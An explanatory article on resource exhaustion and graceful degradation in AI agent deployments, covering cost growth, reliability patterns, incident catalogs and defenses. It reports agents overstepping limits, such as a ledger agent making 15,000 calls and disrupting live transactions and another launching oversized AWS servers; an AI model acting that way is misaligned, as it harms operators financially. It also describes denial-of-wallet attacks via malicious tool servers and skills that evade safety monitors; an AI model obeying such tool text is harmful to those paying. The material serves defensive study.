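# Resource exhaustion and graceful degradation in autonomous agent deployments

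## Agents, the resources they use, and the reliability patterns borrowed for them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result and continues until it or something else ends the task. Each pass uses money, computing time, capacity on a shared service, or the attention of whoever has to check the work. Resource exhaustion occurs when the loop uses up one of these, sometimes before anyone notices. Graceful degradation means providing reduced but predictable service under strain instead of failing outright. Engineers who run large online services have long experience with both, and agent developers now borrow their methods.

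### The agent loop

Suppose a company asks an agent to compare forty supplier invoices with the payments due to go out on Friday and correct any payment that does not match. The agent consists of a model and a host. The model is a trained network that takes in text and produces text, and it can do nothing else on its own. The host is the ordinary software around the model. It assembles the model's input and carries out the model's requests, which it can also refuse or stop.

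The run might go like this:

1. The host sends the model its instructions, a description of the available tools, and the task. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request that the host run a program, query a service or take an action. Here it requests the list of invoices. The host fetches the list and appends it to the text.
2. The host sends everything again, now with the list included. The model requests Friday's payments.
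3. With both lists in its input, the model finds a supplier who billed $1,090 and is due to receive $1,900. It requests cancellation of that payment, and the host cancels it.
4. The model requests a new payment of $1,090, and the host creates it.
5. The model replies with a message that reports the correction. The message contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the same cycle in the documentation for its agent toolkit and calls each pass a turn. The host can cap the number of turns or the money spent. Without a cap, the loop runs until the model stops requesting tools. Anthropic considers this fine for a well-defined task but likely to lead to a long run on a request such as "improve this codebase".

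Providers count and bill text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Everything that the host sends in one call is the context, which grows with every turn because each tool result stays in it. If the first input holds 5,000 tokens and every turn adds 2,000, the five calls above send 45,000 input tokens in total. Fifty calls would send 2.7 million, sixty times as many tokens for ten times as many calls. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, acknowledges this quadratic growth in the data that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sends to the model. Prompt caching reuses the computation from earlier calls, so the computation needed to run the model grows roughly linearly. But it works only while the earlier text stays exactly the same, so changing the list of tools in the middle of a task can prevent the reuse.

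### What an agent can exhaust

The most obvious resources are tokens and the money that pays for them. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding tasks done by agents consumed on average 3,500 times as many tokens as reasoning tasks that a model answers in a single round. An agent can also run out of context, because every model limits how many tokens it accepts in one call. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, but Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive. If the company had written "never cancel a payment over $1,000" only in its first message, the agent could lose that rule during a long run.

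A provider's rate limits cap how much a customer may request in a given period. All of a company's agents may share the same allowance, so one busy agent can leave the others waiting. The machines that run the agents and their tools have finite memory and processor time, and shortages of these tend to spread. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* explains that when an overloaded server runs short of processor time, every request slows down, so more requests are in progress at once and they take up more memory. The services that an agent calls can become overloaded in the same way. The invoice agent, for example, queries an accounting database that people in the finance department are also using.

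Agents also use the attention of the people who supervise them. Google limits its on-call engineers to an average of two incidents per eight-to-twelve-hour shift because, according to the *Introduction* to its book on reliability, they can't investigate problems thoroughly when there are more. An agent that requests approval for each of forty invoices makes the same kind of demand on someone in accounts.

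### Patterns from site reliability engineering

Site reliability engineering is the practice of having software engineers run large online services, mostly by writing software to do the work operators used to do by hand. Ben Treynor Sloss, who joined Google in 2003 to run a production team of seven, built the discipline there. One of its premises is that perfect reliability is the wrong goal for nearly every system, with pacemakers and anti-lock brakes among the exceptions. Engineers expect parts to fail and try to keep the failures small and short. A rewritten edition of Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* covers the impact of AI, but the patterns that agent developers have borrowed are all older than agents.

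A timeout limits how long a caller waits for an answer. Without one, callers pile up behind a service that has stopped responding, each holding memory or a connection, until they fail too. Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* (2007) listed timeouts among its "stability patterns" for production software.

Retry with backoff means repeating a failed call after a pause that grows with each failure. Early Ethernet networks used the idea to keep transmissions from colliding repeatedly on a shared cable. In *HiveMind* (2026), a scheduler for groups of agents, the pause is a base delay that doubles at every attempt, plus a random amount no larger than the base delay, up to a fixed maximum. The random part, called jitter, keeps many callers from retrying at the same moment. *ContinuityBench* (2026), a study of switching between model providers when one fails, reports that synchronized retries overwhelmed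 the backup provider's request quota under heavy traffic.

A circuit breaker blocks calls to a service after a pattern of failure, and later allows a test call to check whether normal work can resume. Nygard popularized the pattern. *Circuit Breaker* (2014), a note on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, gives a simple version that trips after five timeouts in a row. While the breaker is open, callers get an immediate error instead of a long wait, and the load on the struggling service falls.

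Nygard also introduced the bulkhead, named after the walls that divide a ship's hull into watertight compartments. It splits a resource into separate pools so that one failure cannot use up all of it. Netflix, for example, assigned a separate pool of threads (the units in which a program does work in parallel) to each service its software depended on, so a slow service could tie up only its own pool.

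Backpressure is a signal from an overloaded component that slows down those sending it work. Load shedding means refusing some work so that the rest can finish. Google's book is a standard reference for both. Google's *Handling Overload* describes clients that track how many requests they have made in the last two minutes and how many the service accepted. Once a client has made twice as many requests as the service accepted, it starts to reject some of its own requests before they reach the network. The book's simplest example of load shedding is a server that returns "service unavailable" to new requests whenever too many are already in progress.

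Fail-safe defaults come from computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) credit E. Glaser with suggesting in 1965 that a system should deny access unless a rule explicitly permits it. They argue that an error in a rule granting permission tends to lock out someone who should get in, and who will soon complain, while an error in a rule forbidding access tends to let someone in, which nobody may notice. The safe action here is to refuse, which suits the protection of stored information but suits an agent in the middle of a payment less well.

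Several agent frameworks already include these patterns. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that run on small models, includes timeouts, retries, a circuit breaker, bulkheads and a tool that injects faults for testing. Its stated aim is to let agents keep working when services are unreliable. This addresses only part of the problem, because the agent can also be unreliable, and the patterns were designed for more predictable callers.

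### How agents differ from web services

A circuit breaker counts errors and timeouts, but an agent can fail while every one of its calls succeeds. Suppose the invoice agent misreads a date and keeps requesting the payments for the wrong Friday. The database returns a well-formed list each time, and in Fowler's simple version each success resets the failure count to zero, so the breaker would never trip. Finishing a task doesn't show that the agent did it correctly either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives figures for 1,750 runs of four models on fifty tasks. One model submitted work in every run but solved the problem in only 44% of them, so a host that treated submission as success would have been wrong about that model more than half the time. This result covers one model on coding tasks, and ordinary web services also return wrong answers marked as successes.

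The cost of a task is also hard to know in advance. Web services have a mild form of this problem, and Google's engineers abandoned requests per second as a measure of capacity because some requests use far more resources than others. With agents, usage can vary widely even when the request is the same. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites earlier work in which one run of a prompt used 30 times as many tokens as another. In its own coding experiments, cutting a full specification down to a plain description raised token use by 29.7%, so clear instructions save money, but no version of the prompt changed the spread between runs. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* adds that the most expensive problems also vary the most. A thirtyfold gap is presumably near the extreme. Still, a company that sets its spending limit just above the average cost will cut off some legitimate work, and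 raising the limit to cover the worst case means paying for a good deal of waste before it takes effect.

Agents also differ in how they retry, because the agent itself decides whether to try again. Google's clients follow fixed rules: they give up on a request after three attempts, and they retry only while retries make up less than 10% of their traffic. When a datacenter is rejecting most requests, the first rule alone would let traffic grow to almost three times its normal level, and adding the second limits it to about 1.1 times. Google also wants only the layer directly above the failure to retry, since attempts at several layers multiply. The model adds another layer, which has no such rule. When a tool call fails, the error enters the context as text, and the model may repeat the call, rephrase it, or look for an equivalent tool. Anthropic observes that when the host denies a tool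 call, Claude typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. If the host's software attempts every call three times and the model makes the call four times, the service receives twelve requests.

*HiveMind* deals with part of this by hiding temporary errors from the agent. Software between the agent and the model provider retries failed requests, so the agent only experiences a longer wait. This gives the model one less occasion to improvise, but it doesn't stop a model from repeating calls that have already succeeded. A simple cap on the number of turns isn't a complete solution either, because the host's own retries can interfere with it. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalog of 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, describes a test in which none of ten runs finished. The model occasionally produced malformed tool calls, and the framework's internal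 retries ran out before its turn limit could apply.

Finally, an agent acts on the world, and a limit may stop it partway through an action. Repeating a web search is harmless, but repeating a payment is harmless only if the payment system recognizes the second request as a copy of the first. The payment is then idempotent, meaning that carrying it out several times has the same effect as carrying it out once. Suppose the invoice agent requests the new payment and the connection times out. The payment may or may not have been created, so a routine retry could pay the supplier twice. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a proposed defense against attacks that exhaust an agent's resources, therefore forbids retrying any action with an unknown outcome until a trusted check has established what happened.

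Payment services faced this problem long before agents existed and have good solutions to it. But their engineers wrote the steps in advance and could prepare a way to undo each one. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can be sure beforehand which actions it will have taken when it reaches a limit.

### Overload, graceful degradation and the safe state

A system is overloaded when more work arrives than it can process. Overload often reduces the amount of work completed as well as delaying it. In Google's example, a group of servers that can handle 1,000 requests per second receives 1,200 and completes well under 1,000, because the servers begin to crash or miss their deadlines. Graceful degradation avoids this by reducing the work done for each request. An overloaded search engine can search only the data it holds in memory. The invoice agent could compare the two lists, report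 the mismatches, and leave the corrections to a person.

A safe state is a condition in which a system can remain for some time without causing unacceptable harm. A search engine can reach one by returning an error, because nothing has changed and the user can try again later, but a pacemaker cannot reach one just by stopping. This is the hardest of the three ideas to apply to agents, because whether an agent can safely stop depends on what it has already done and what will happen in its absence. For example, the supplier receives $810 too much on Friday if the host halts the invoice agent after the second step, and receives nothing if the host halts it after the third.

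## How agents run up costs with no attacker involved

An agent can overspend without being attacked if it keeps retrying a failing step, passes work back and forth with another agent, starts too many subtasks, or repeatedly checks on an unfinished job. Each of these adds calls to the model, and the calls get more expensive as the run goes on because the host sends the whole growing context every time.

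### A context that grows with every call

Let the initial prompt be P tokens long, and let each call add T tokens, counting both the model's reply and the tool result. The first call then sends P tokens, the second P + T, and the k-th P + (k−1)T. Over N calls the model reads

N·P + T·N(N−1)/2

input tokens. The first term is the initial prompt, sent N times. The second covers everything added since, and it grows roughly with the square of N.

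With P = 4,000 and T = 2,000, fifty calls read 2.65 million tokens and a hundred calls read 10.3 million, nearly four times as many. The second term is larger from the sixth call on, so in a long run the initial prompt adds little to the total. The host sends 202,000 tokens on the hundredth call alone. The timing of a large tool result also matters. If the tenth call brings back a log file of 20,000 tokens and the run goes on to a hundred calls, the host sends that file ninety times, for a total of 1.8 million tokens.

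Prompt caching lowers the bill but doesn't remove the squared term. Suppose the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for text it has already processed. Each token is new the first time the agent sends it, so the provider charges full price for P + T(N−1) tokens and a tenth of that price for the rest.

| Calls | Tokens in the last call | Total input tokens | Cost with caching, in full-price tokens |
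|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22,000 | 130,000 | 33,000 |
| 50 | 102,000 | 2.65 million | 357,000 |
| 100 | 202,000 | 10.3 million | 1.21 million |
| 200 | 402,000 | 40.6 million | 4.42 million |

Caching cuts the input cost of a hundred calls by 88%, but going from fifty calls to a hundred still multiplies the bill by 3.4. According to Bolin, caching makes the provider's computation grow roughly linearly. The customer's bill still grows faster than linearly as long as the provider charges for reused tokens.

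If a change near the start of the context breaks the cache just before the hundredth call, that call costs about nine times as much. Prices can also jump at a threshold. In *The 272K Tripwire*, a post on a blog about Codex, Vaughan (2026) warns that letting the context grow past 272,000 tokens with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 can double the bill. The context in the example above would pass that threshold at call 136.

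Shortening the context is the obvious remedy, but it can also go wrong. *Token Budgets* includes two reports about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which compaction, the step that shortens the context, went into a loop. One user spent $235 in four days. In Mastra, an open-source agent framework, a component that used a second model to observe the run sent up to 2 million tokens in a single call. The developers of another framework, smolagents, decided against shortening earlier steps because, a maintainer wrote, "that would introduce silent errors". The worry is reasonable, but their decision leaves users paying for the full context.

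### Repeating a step

A late failure is expensive because the context has grown. Suppose an agent makes twenty useful calls, gets stuck, and tries the same step thirty more times. At the sizes above, the model reads 460,000 tokens during the useful calls and 2.19 million during the failed attempts. Nothing in the loop itself prevents this, because a model with an unfinished task in its context may well request another tool call.

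Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy, describes a much larger case. Pogorelec (2026) covers it in a news story, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) goes through the sequence in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A global financial-services provider had an agent reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger, with permission to read and change internal billing databases. The agent reached a corrupted null value (a damaged marker for missing data) and called a formatting tool to handle the record, but the tool failed. The agent kept trying to force a correction, and every attempt set off another burst of paid calls. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 calls and ran up about $50,000 in charges, and it also disrupted live business transactions.

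That is more than four calls a second, averaging a little over $3 each. An agent that waits for each reply before choosing its next step would struggle to go that fast, so many of the calls probably ran in parallel. At that speed, someone who checked the spending hourly could have missed the whole episode. The company is unnamed, so outsiders can't check the figures.

Churchill concludes that a spending report is no protection, because it arrives after the money is spent, and that the host should have checked a limit before each paid call. He adds that adversarial testing could not have found the problem, since nothing adversarial happened. That is true of tests that only simulate attacks, but testers who gave the agent damaged records and broken tools might well have found it. The disruption to transactions had a separate cause, which was that the agent could change the live system directly.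 If it had been able only to propose corrections, the same loop would have wasted money without affecting that system.

An agent can also run up costs by repeating a step that works. In May 2026 an operator told an agent to index DN42, a hobbyist network whose members practice the routing methods used on the internet's backbone. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the agent's first message, in which the agent asked an administrator to register it because its instructions prevented it from writing code in repositories. The agent also mentioned a deadline the following week, when its key to the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) would expire.

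The operator had been much more careful about code than about money. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the key gave the agent full access to the AWS account. For the scan, the agent selected five large servers with 48 processors each, plus load balancers to divide the traffic among them. It then repeatedly applied its deployment template, a file that specifies what AWS should create, which duplicated the whole setup. The operator noticed a day later, when a charge of $6,531.30 reached the card. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. People who followed the case estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

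A token limit would not have prevented this, because rented servers keep costing money even if the agent makes no more calls. A spending alert would have come late. InfoQ points out that AWS billing data can lag by up to 24 hours, while AWS logs server launches within minutes, so an alert on launches could have reached the operator on the first day.

The agent chose the oversized servers itself, but members of the network may have added to the bill. Lan Tian's post also has sections on gaslighting the agent and on wasting its outgoing traffic.

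### Two agents handing work back and forth

Suppose the company with the invoice agent adds a second agent to check its corrections. The first agent submits a payment, the checker objects, the first agent revises the payment, and the checker objects again. If the checker requires a purchase-order number that the invoice doesn't have, no revision will pass. Yet each handover looks like progress, because the receiving agent gets a well-formed reply with something new to respond to.

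Two email accounts with automatic replies can also keep answering each other, but email costs almost nothing. When two agents do this, both of their contexts grow. If each agent makes thirty calls at the sizes used above, together they read 1.98 million input tokens over a single payment.

A cap on turns may not stop two agents from handing a task back and forth. If the host applies the cap to each run of an agent, and every handover starts a new run, the count resets to zero each time. The cap has to apply to the whole task and count both agents' turns.

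Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* describes a shared laboratory setting where agents had persistent memory, email, chat and the ability to run commands. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks and saw uncontrolled resource consumption, among other failures. The study was exploratory and some of the interactions were deliberately hostile, so it can't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

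### Fan-out

Fan-out is when one agent starts many subtasks or other agents. The number of agents grows quickly if the new ones can do the same. If every agent starts five others, the third level down has 125 agents, for a total of 156 including the first.

Fan-out can also save money. In the earlier example, a hundred calls in a single context read 10.3 million tokens. If five agents divide those calls equally and each starts from the original 4,000-token prompt, they read only 2.3 million in total, excluding the parent's own calls, because each context stays shorter. The saving disappears if each agent starts with a copy of the parent's history. With 100,000 tokens of history each, the five agents read 11.9 million, more than the single agent.

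Codex users report in *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that subagents receive the parent's full history by default. One contributor suggests instructing the model to pass on less, but acknowledges that the instruction is only advisory because Codex had no setting to change the default. The same contributor limits the number of subagents open at once to two, which slows the spending, but a long session can still use fifty in total.

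Vaughan (2026), in *The Ultra Mode Trade-Off*, estimates that a standard Codex session uses 50,000 to 150,000 tokens, while a session with four subagents on the same task uses 300,000 to 900,000. Vaughan calls this a six- to twelvefold increase, although both the low and high estimates rise by a factor of six. By the same estimates, five to ten four-subagent sessions can use up a shared five-hour allocation that would otherwise cover at least 75 standard ones. These are a commentator's estimates, and they don't show whether the extra agents did better work.

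The total cost is also harder to see when many agents run at once. *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex did not add up token use across a session's parallel threads until August 2026. Each thread could look modest while the session as a whole was expensive. Agents can still exceed a shared budget if several check it at the same moment, because each may find enough left before the others' use is recorded.

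### Polling while waiting

An agent may start a slow step, such as a test suite or a data export, and have nothing to do until it finishes. If the host has no way to wake the model when the result arrives, the model may poll, which means repeatedly requesting the status until the step is done. Polling costs almost nothing in ordinary software because a status request is tiny, but when a model polls, every check sends the entire context.

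If an agent with 100,000 tokens in its context waits an hour and checks once a minute, and each check adds 200 tokens, it will send about 6.35 million input tokens in total. If the host did the checking itself and called the model only once, at the end, it would send about 100,000.

If cached text is billed at a tenth of the full price and survives from one check to the next, caching would cut the cost of the sixty checks to about 650,000 full-price tokens. Providers keep cached text only for a limited time, so checking less often may save less than expected. If the cache expires between checks, six checks at ten-minute intervals cost about 600,000 full-price tokens, only slightly less than checking every minute with a working cache.

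Polling is hard to recognize as waste because every reply is correct and the job usually finishes. A detector that looks for repeated identical calls would catch polling, but it might also stop an agent that was right to wait.

### A catalog of 63 incidents

Individual cases can't show whether the same faults turn up in unrelated systems, so *Token Budgets* catalogs reports from multiple projects. Its author, Sajjad Khan, considered agent projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with at least 1,000 stars, a rough sign of popularity. Khan kept the 21 that offered a budget setting or had a report of runaway costs. Searching their bug reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway" produced 167 candidates, of which 110 went into the catalog. Each entry had to describe a loss in money or tokens, identify a specific mechanism, or include a maintainer's acknowledgment of the problem.

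Of the 110 entries, 63 are confirmed incidents, 28 are gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 are requests for a budget feature, and 5 are borderline. Most of the losses are far below Mandiant's figure. One user's unintended spending of about $2,150 dominates the catalog's total.

Khan sorted all 110 entries, and not only the confirmed incidents, into eight groups by mechanism:

| Group | Entries | Frameworks |
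|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Costs that are hard to observe | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 |
| Amplification through storage | 13 | 5 |
| Missing budget feature | 12 | 6 |
| Fan-out through delegation | 11 | 6 |
| Provider settings silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media that raise costs | 6 | 2 |

Retry loops rank first and appear in the most frameworks. Polling and back-and-forth between agents are not separate categories, so concern about them is based more on calculation than on recorded incidents.

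The exact counts are not very reliable. A second rater sorted the entries without seeing the first rater's labels, and the two agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44. Kappa is (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of entries on which the raters agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The raters agreed more on costs that are hard to observe (0.78) and on images and other media (0.65), but the other groups overlap. This may be partly because some groups describe a way of spending money and others describe why nobody stopped it. For example, a retry loop in a framework without a budget feature could reasonably go in either kind of group.

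Agreement was much higher, at 0.84, when two raters classified entries as fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' remarks or feature requests. Unfixed bugs were still hard to distinguish from feature requests, and Khan warns that the count of 63 depends partly on where that line is drawn. The catalog is therefore good evidence that these are real complaints about cost, but weaker evidence that retry loops lead by this margin.

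Khan's study can't show how often agents overspend. Khan chose projects partly because they had cost problems and then searched them for cost problems, so the method was bound to find some. Estimating a frequency would also require counting the runs in which nothing went wrong, and people don't file bug reports about those. The study also leaves out closed products such as Cursor, a commercial coding tool.

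To test the first of these problems, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without selecting for cost complaints and read 186 of their bug reports. Qualifying reports turned up in 12 of the 20, and the main groups appeared again. The pattern is therefore less likely to be a product of the original search, although only one person classified the reports and had seen just the title and first comment of many of them. The result counts projects with at least one qualifying report and doesn't measure the share of runs that overspend. The catalog has 18 entries from 2023, 25 from 2024, 52 from 2025 and 15 from the first four months of 2026, but these counts don't establish a trend because the number of agent projects was growing over the same years.

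Khan also found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it, but a catalog built from complaints would rarely include an overrun that never happened. The finding that fixes usually arrive quickly, in several cases on the day of the report, applies only to the 27 entries labeled as fixed bugs. Another 55 were labeled as unfixed.

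## Attacks that make an agent overspend

An attacker can deliberately cause the kind of waste that agents produce by accident. In a denial-of-wallet attack, the attacker harms the victim by making them pay for useless computation, without having to steal anything.

### From cloud computing to agents

An ordinary denial-of-service attack floods a server with requests until it can no longer answer real users. A cloud service that adds capacity automatically may stay up during the flood, but its owner pays for the extra capacity. Running up the owner's bill this way is called denial of wallet. Kelly, Glavin and Barrett formalized it in 2021 for serverless computing, in which a provider runs a customer's code on request and charges for what it uses. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents.

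An agent's own loop can make the flood of requests that an attacker would otherwise have to send. Zhang and colleagues assume only that the attacker controls a tool the agent is already allowed to use. The attacker needs no password, access to the company's files or control over the model. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard, and strangers may run the servers behind those tools. Suppose the invoice agent uses one of these tools to look up exchange rates. The tool returns a plausible answer, a lot of useless text and a reason to call again. The host adds the whole reply to the context, and the company pays for the model to read it on every later call.

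The attack keeps adding to the host's bill unless there is a spending limit. With a limit, the attack can use up the money before the agent finishes the task, so a denial of wallet becomes a denial of service.

Security organizations now treat this as a standard risk. In August, OWASP (2026), a community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, updated its Top 10 for applications built on language models. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, "unbounded consumption" is sixth on the new list. It was tenth in the 2025 edition.

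### Why the attack is hard to see

A host that checks only an agent's final answer may miss an attack that makes the agent overspend. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that alters the text tool servers show to an agent but leaves the tools' final results unchanged. On one benchmark, the attack made an agent running Llama 3.3 write an average of 81,830 tokens per query instead of 260. The attack worked and the answer was still correct on 96.2% of queries, while the success rate with the original servers was 98.1%.

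The drop was larger for other models. Across six models and two benchmarks, the attack worked and the agent answered correctly on 76% to 96% of queries, compared with success rates of 84% to 100% without an attack. The largest gap for a single model was 19 percentage points, though some of it may come from queries where the attack failed and the agent answered correctly, because the rates under attack exclude them.

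Zhou and colleagues also tried applying two safety models to the whole run, and prompting the agent's model to check its own behavior. Each of the three methods flagged fewer than 3% of the attacked runs. Safety models are meant to detect harmful content, and a long series of tool calls doesn't contain any.

The attack is easier to notice on some tasks than on others. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, added malicious tools to an agent's normal ones. On difficult science questions, most models kept at least 90% of their usual accuracy while using 2.5 to 10.8 times as many tokens. On a programming test, three of the six models fell below 10% accuracy. Someone would probably notice such a large drop, although they might blame the model before suspecting a tool.

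What users see also depends on the interface. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a chat window may display every tool call, a terminal may show only short progress messages, and a scheduled run may show nothing until someone reads the logs or the bill. In the test where cost rose by the largest proportion, a request cost 29 cents instead of 2. Few people would notice the difference on one request, but at a thousand requests a day it would add about $267 to the daily bill.

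### What the attacks enlarge

Zhang and colleagues calculate the cost of a run with N calls as

C = Σ (pᵢ · r_in + oᵢ · r_out), summed over i = 1 to N

where pᵢ and oᵢ are the input and output tokens in call i, and r_in and r_out are the prices per token. An attacker can increase the input, the output or the number of calls.

Four of the six attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested mainly increase the amount of text from earlier tool results that stays in the context. The total cost of this text can grow with the square of the number of calls.

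An attack that enlarges an agent's output adds more cost per token than one that enlarges its input. At the prices Zhang and colleagues use for Mistral Small 4, a million tokens cost $0.60 as output, $0.15 as new input and $0.015 as cached input, so one output token costs as much as four new input tokens or forty cached ones. Zhou and colleagues' attack mainly enlarges output, but it also adds turns because each reply has a maximum length. *OTora*, a 2026 framework for testing agents against attacks, covers both longer reasoning and extra tool use on tasks that the agent still completes correctly.

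Lee and colleagues' attack makes the agent take more turns. Their tools' descriptions and replies lead the agent back to tools it has already called, although each call looks reasonable by itself. Token use still rose as much as fifteenfold when the researchers set the model to reason more briefly, because that setting shortens each turn and most of the tokens came from additional turns.

An attack meant to increase one of these quantities can increase another. Dong and colleagues tested a malicious skill (an installable set of instructions) for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. The skill was meant to make the model write at length, but the models often produced the text with a short script instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro never wrote more than about 1,300 tokens in total, but its cumulative input rose from 13,337 tokens to 218,697 because each extra step sent the context again. A cap on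 reply length would have done little to limit this increase.

An attacker can also exhaust the memory or disk space of the machine that runs the agent. Luo, Dai and colleagues, in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, built AgentDoS, a testing tool that sends requests to an agent, measures how much memory and disk space they use, and refines the most demanding ones. The tool found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of 20 popular open-source agents. Developers had often kept files and records indefinitely because they couldn't predict what the agent would need later. AutoGPT, which had seven of the flaws, now limits each download to 100 MB and each run's folder to 1 GB, and deletes the folder when the task ends.

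Luo and colleagues gave each agent only the minimum hardware it required, so a larger machine would take longer to fill. These flaws cause denial of service, and they cause denial of wallet only if the owner pays for storage or memory that expands automatically.

### What the published ratios compare

The studies of token use report their results as ratios, but each one divides different quantities:

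| Study | Largest ratio | Attacked quantity | Divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 658 | Output tokens per query with a malicious tool server | Output tokens with the original server |
| Lee and colleagues | 142 | Input and output tokens with 14 malicious tools added | Input and output tokens without them |
| Dong and colleagues | 16 | Cumulative input tokens for a request with the malicious skill | Cumulative input tokens for a comparable normal request |
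| Zhang and colleagues | 14,293 | All input tokens in a session | Input tokens in that session's first call |

Much of the 658-fold increase that Zhou and colleagues report is due to a small baseline, since the model averaged 87 output tokens normally and 57,255 under attack. Another model wrote more under attack, 90,298 tokens, but its increase was only 95-fold because it normally wrote 950. The experiments ran in a simulator with prepared tool results, so token use in a real deployment could differ.

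The 142-fold increase in Lee and colleagues' study is an average over seven programming problems for the model MiniMax-M2, whose token use rose from 45,900 to 6.5 million. The lowest average among the five models tested was 5.5-fold. Some runs ended only when they exhausted their budgets, so their ratios depend partly on the limits the researchers set.

The first version of *Clawdrain*, in March 2026, reported a ratio of 6 to 7, and about 9 for a run that failed. The revised version reports ratios from 2.7 to 16.4 across three commercial models. A normal OpenClaw request already sends 13,000 to 61,000 input tokens, which keeps these ratios low. One of the attacked configurations cost about $1.01 per request instead of $0.19 and didn't return the expected result.

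The ratio of 14,293 doesn't compare an attacked session with a normal one. An ordinary run of a hundred calls, with an input that starts at 4,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 with each call, would have a ratio of 2,575. Zhang and colleagues' normal sessions were much shorter, and those with Mistral-Large, the model that produced the maximum, had a median ratio of 24. The maximum is about 600 times that median, which is a fairer indication of what the attack added.

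### How much the attacks cost in 243 runs

Zhang and colleagues' main experiment consisted of 243 runs, with and without attacks, on six model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-Large, Llama 3.3, Nemotron and Qwen 3. Several are well behind current models. Each run started in a fresh session with a request of 2 to 10 tokens.

The researchers could calculate a cost for 78 sessions, including a few from outside the main set. The 69 attacked sessions cost 82 cents on average and $3.40 at most, compared with 1.4 cents on average and 2.5 cents at most for the nine normal ones. The study doesn't link the $3.40 session to the ratio of 14,293. The cost of a single session is small, but a popular agent may run thousands of sessions a day.

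The cost depended heavily on how many turns the agent took. All nine runs of the simplest attack on Llama 3.3 ended within two turns, while the same attack on Mistral-Large produced a median ratio of 4,337. The ratio and the number of turns had a correlation of 0.79 across combinations of model and attack.

In a separate test, the researchers compared attacked and normal sessions of exactly four turns each. The simplest attack raised the cost by only 25% to 31%, which suggests most of the extra cost in the main experiment came from prolonging the run.

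Hosts can't rely on the model to stop early, though. In eleven runs of another attack on Llama 3.3, the median ratio was 1, meaning the session ended after a single call, but the highest was 2,436.

### Keeping, dropping or compressing tool results

A host could reduce the cost by removing old tool results, but the agent may still need them. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of handling old results on the model providers Groq and Mistral. The host either kept every result in full, replaced each one with a short note of where it came from, or replaced it with a summary of the facts. Ordinary software generated the summaries using fixed rules, so they required no extra model calls.

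On tasks where the results repeated facts and added useless material, keeping all of them cost 22% to 36% more than dropping old results and 21% to 30% more than compressing them. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents succeeded in only 2 of 12 cases on each provider when their history was dropped. When it was compressed, they succeeded in 10 of 12 on one provider and 11 of 12 on the other.

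Compression therefore kept most of the benefit of the full history at a lower price. The savings, typically about a hundredth of a cent, look small beside the ratios above, partly because these sessions cost little to begin with. Longer runs should save proportionally more, since each retained result would otherwise be sent back to the model many more times. The method also relies on the host's software to identify which facts matter, which is probably harder with free-form text than with the structured records in the experiment.

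### Four limits on the host

Compression makes each call cheaper but doesn't limit how many calls the agent makes. *Bounded Autonomy* proposes one defense against such attacks, and Zhang and colleagues tested another, in which the host checks four limits before it sends tool results back to the model. Their middle settings were:

| What the host limits | Setting |
|---|---|
| Input tokens | 20,000 per turn and 50,000 per session |
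| Growth of the context in one turn | 10,000 tokens, or three times the first input if the growth also exceeds 2,000 tokens |
| Tool use | 5 turns in a row, 3 calls per turn and 15 calls in total |
| Spending | $0.10 per session |

The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks at strict, middle and relaxed settings, and the limits stopped all 123 replays. The growth limit mattered most. When they turned it off, five of six sample attacks cost 4 to 15 times as much before another limit stopped them. The growth limit mistakenly interrupted only 2 of 1,050 normal runs. In seven sequences designed with knowledge of the limits, the highest cost was $0.105, slightly above the spending limit, because the host can block the next call but can't undo the one that exceeded the limit.

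Replaying an attack can't show how it would respond to being stopped, so the researchers also tested the limits in live sessions. The host stopped 23 of 25 attacks, and a provider's own size limit stopped the other two.

At its middle setting, the limit on tool use interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps, each at the sixth turn. The researchers replaced it with a rule that accounted for context growth. The new rule interrupted none of the 60, and the four limits together still stopped all 41 recorded attacks, but the $0.10 spending limit then cut off seven of the workflows.

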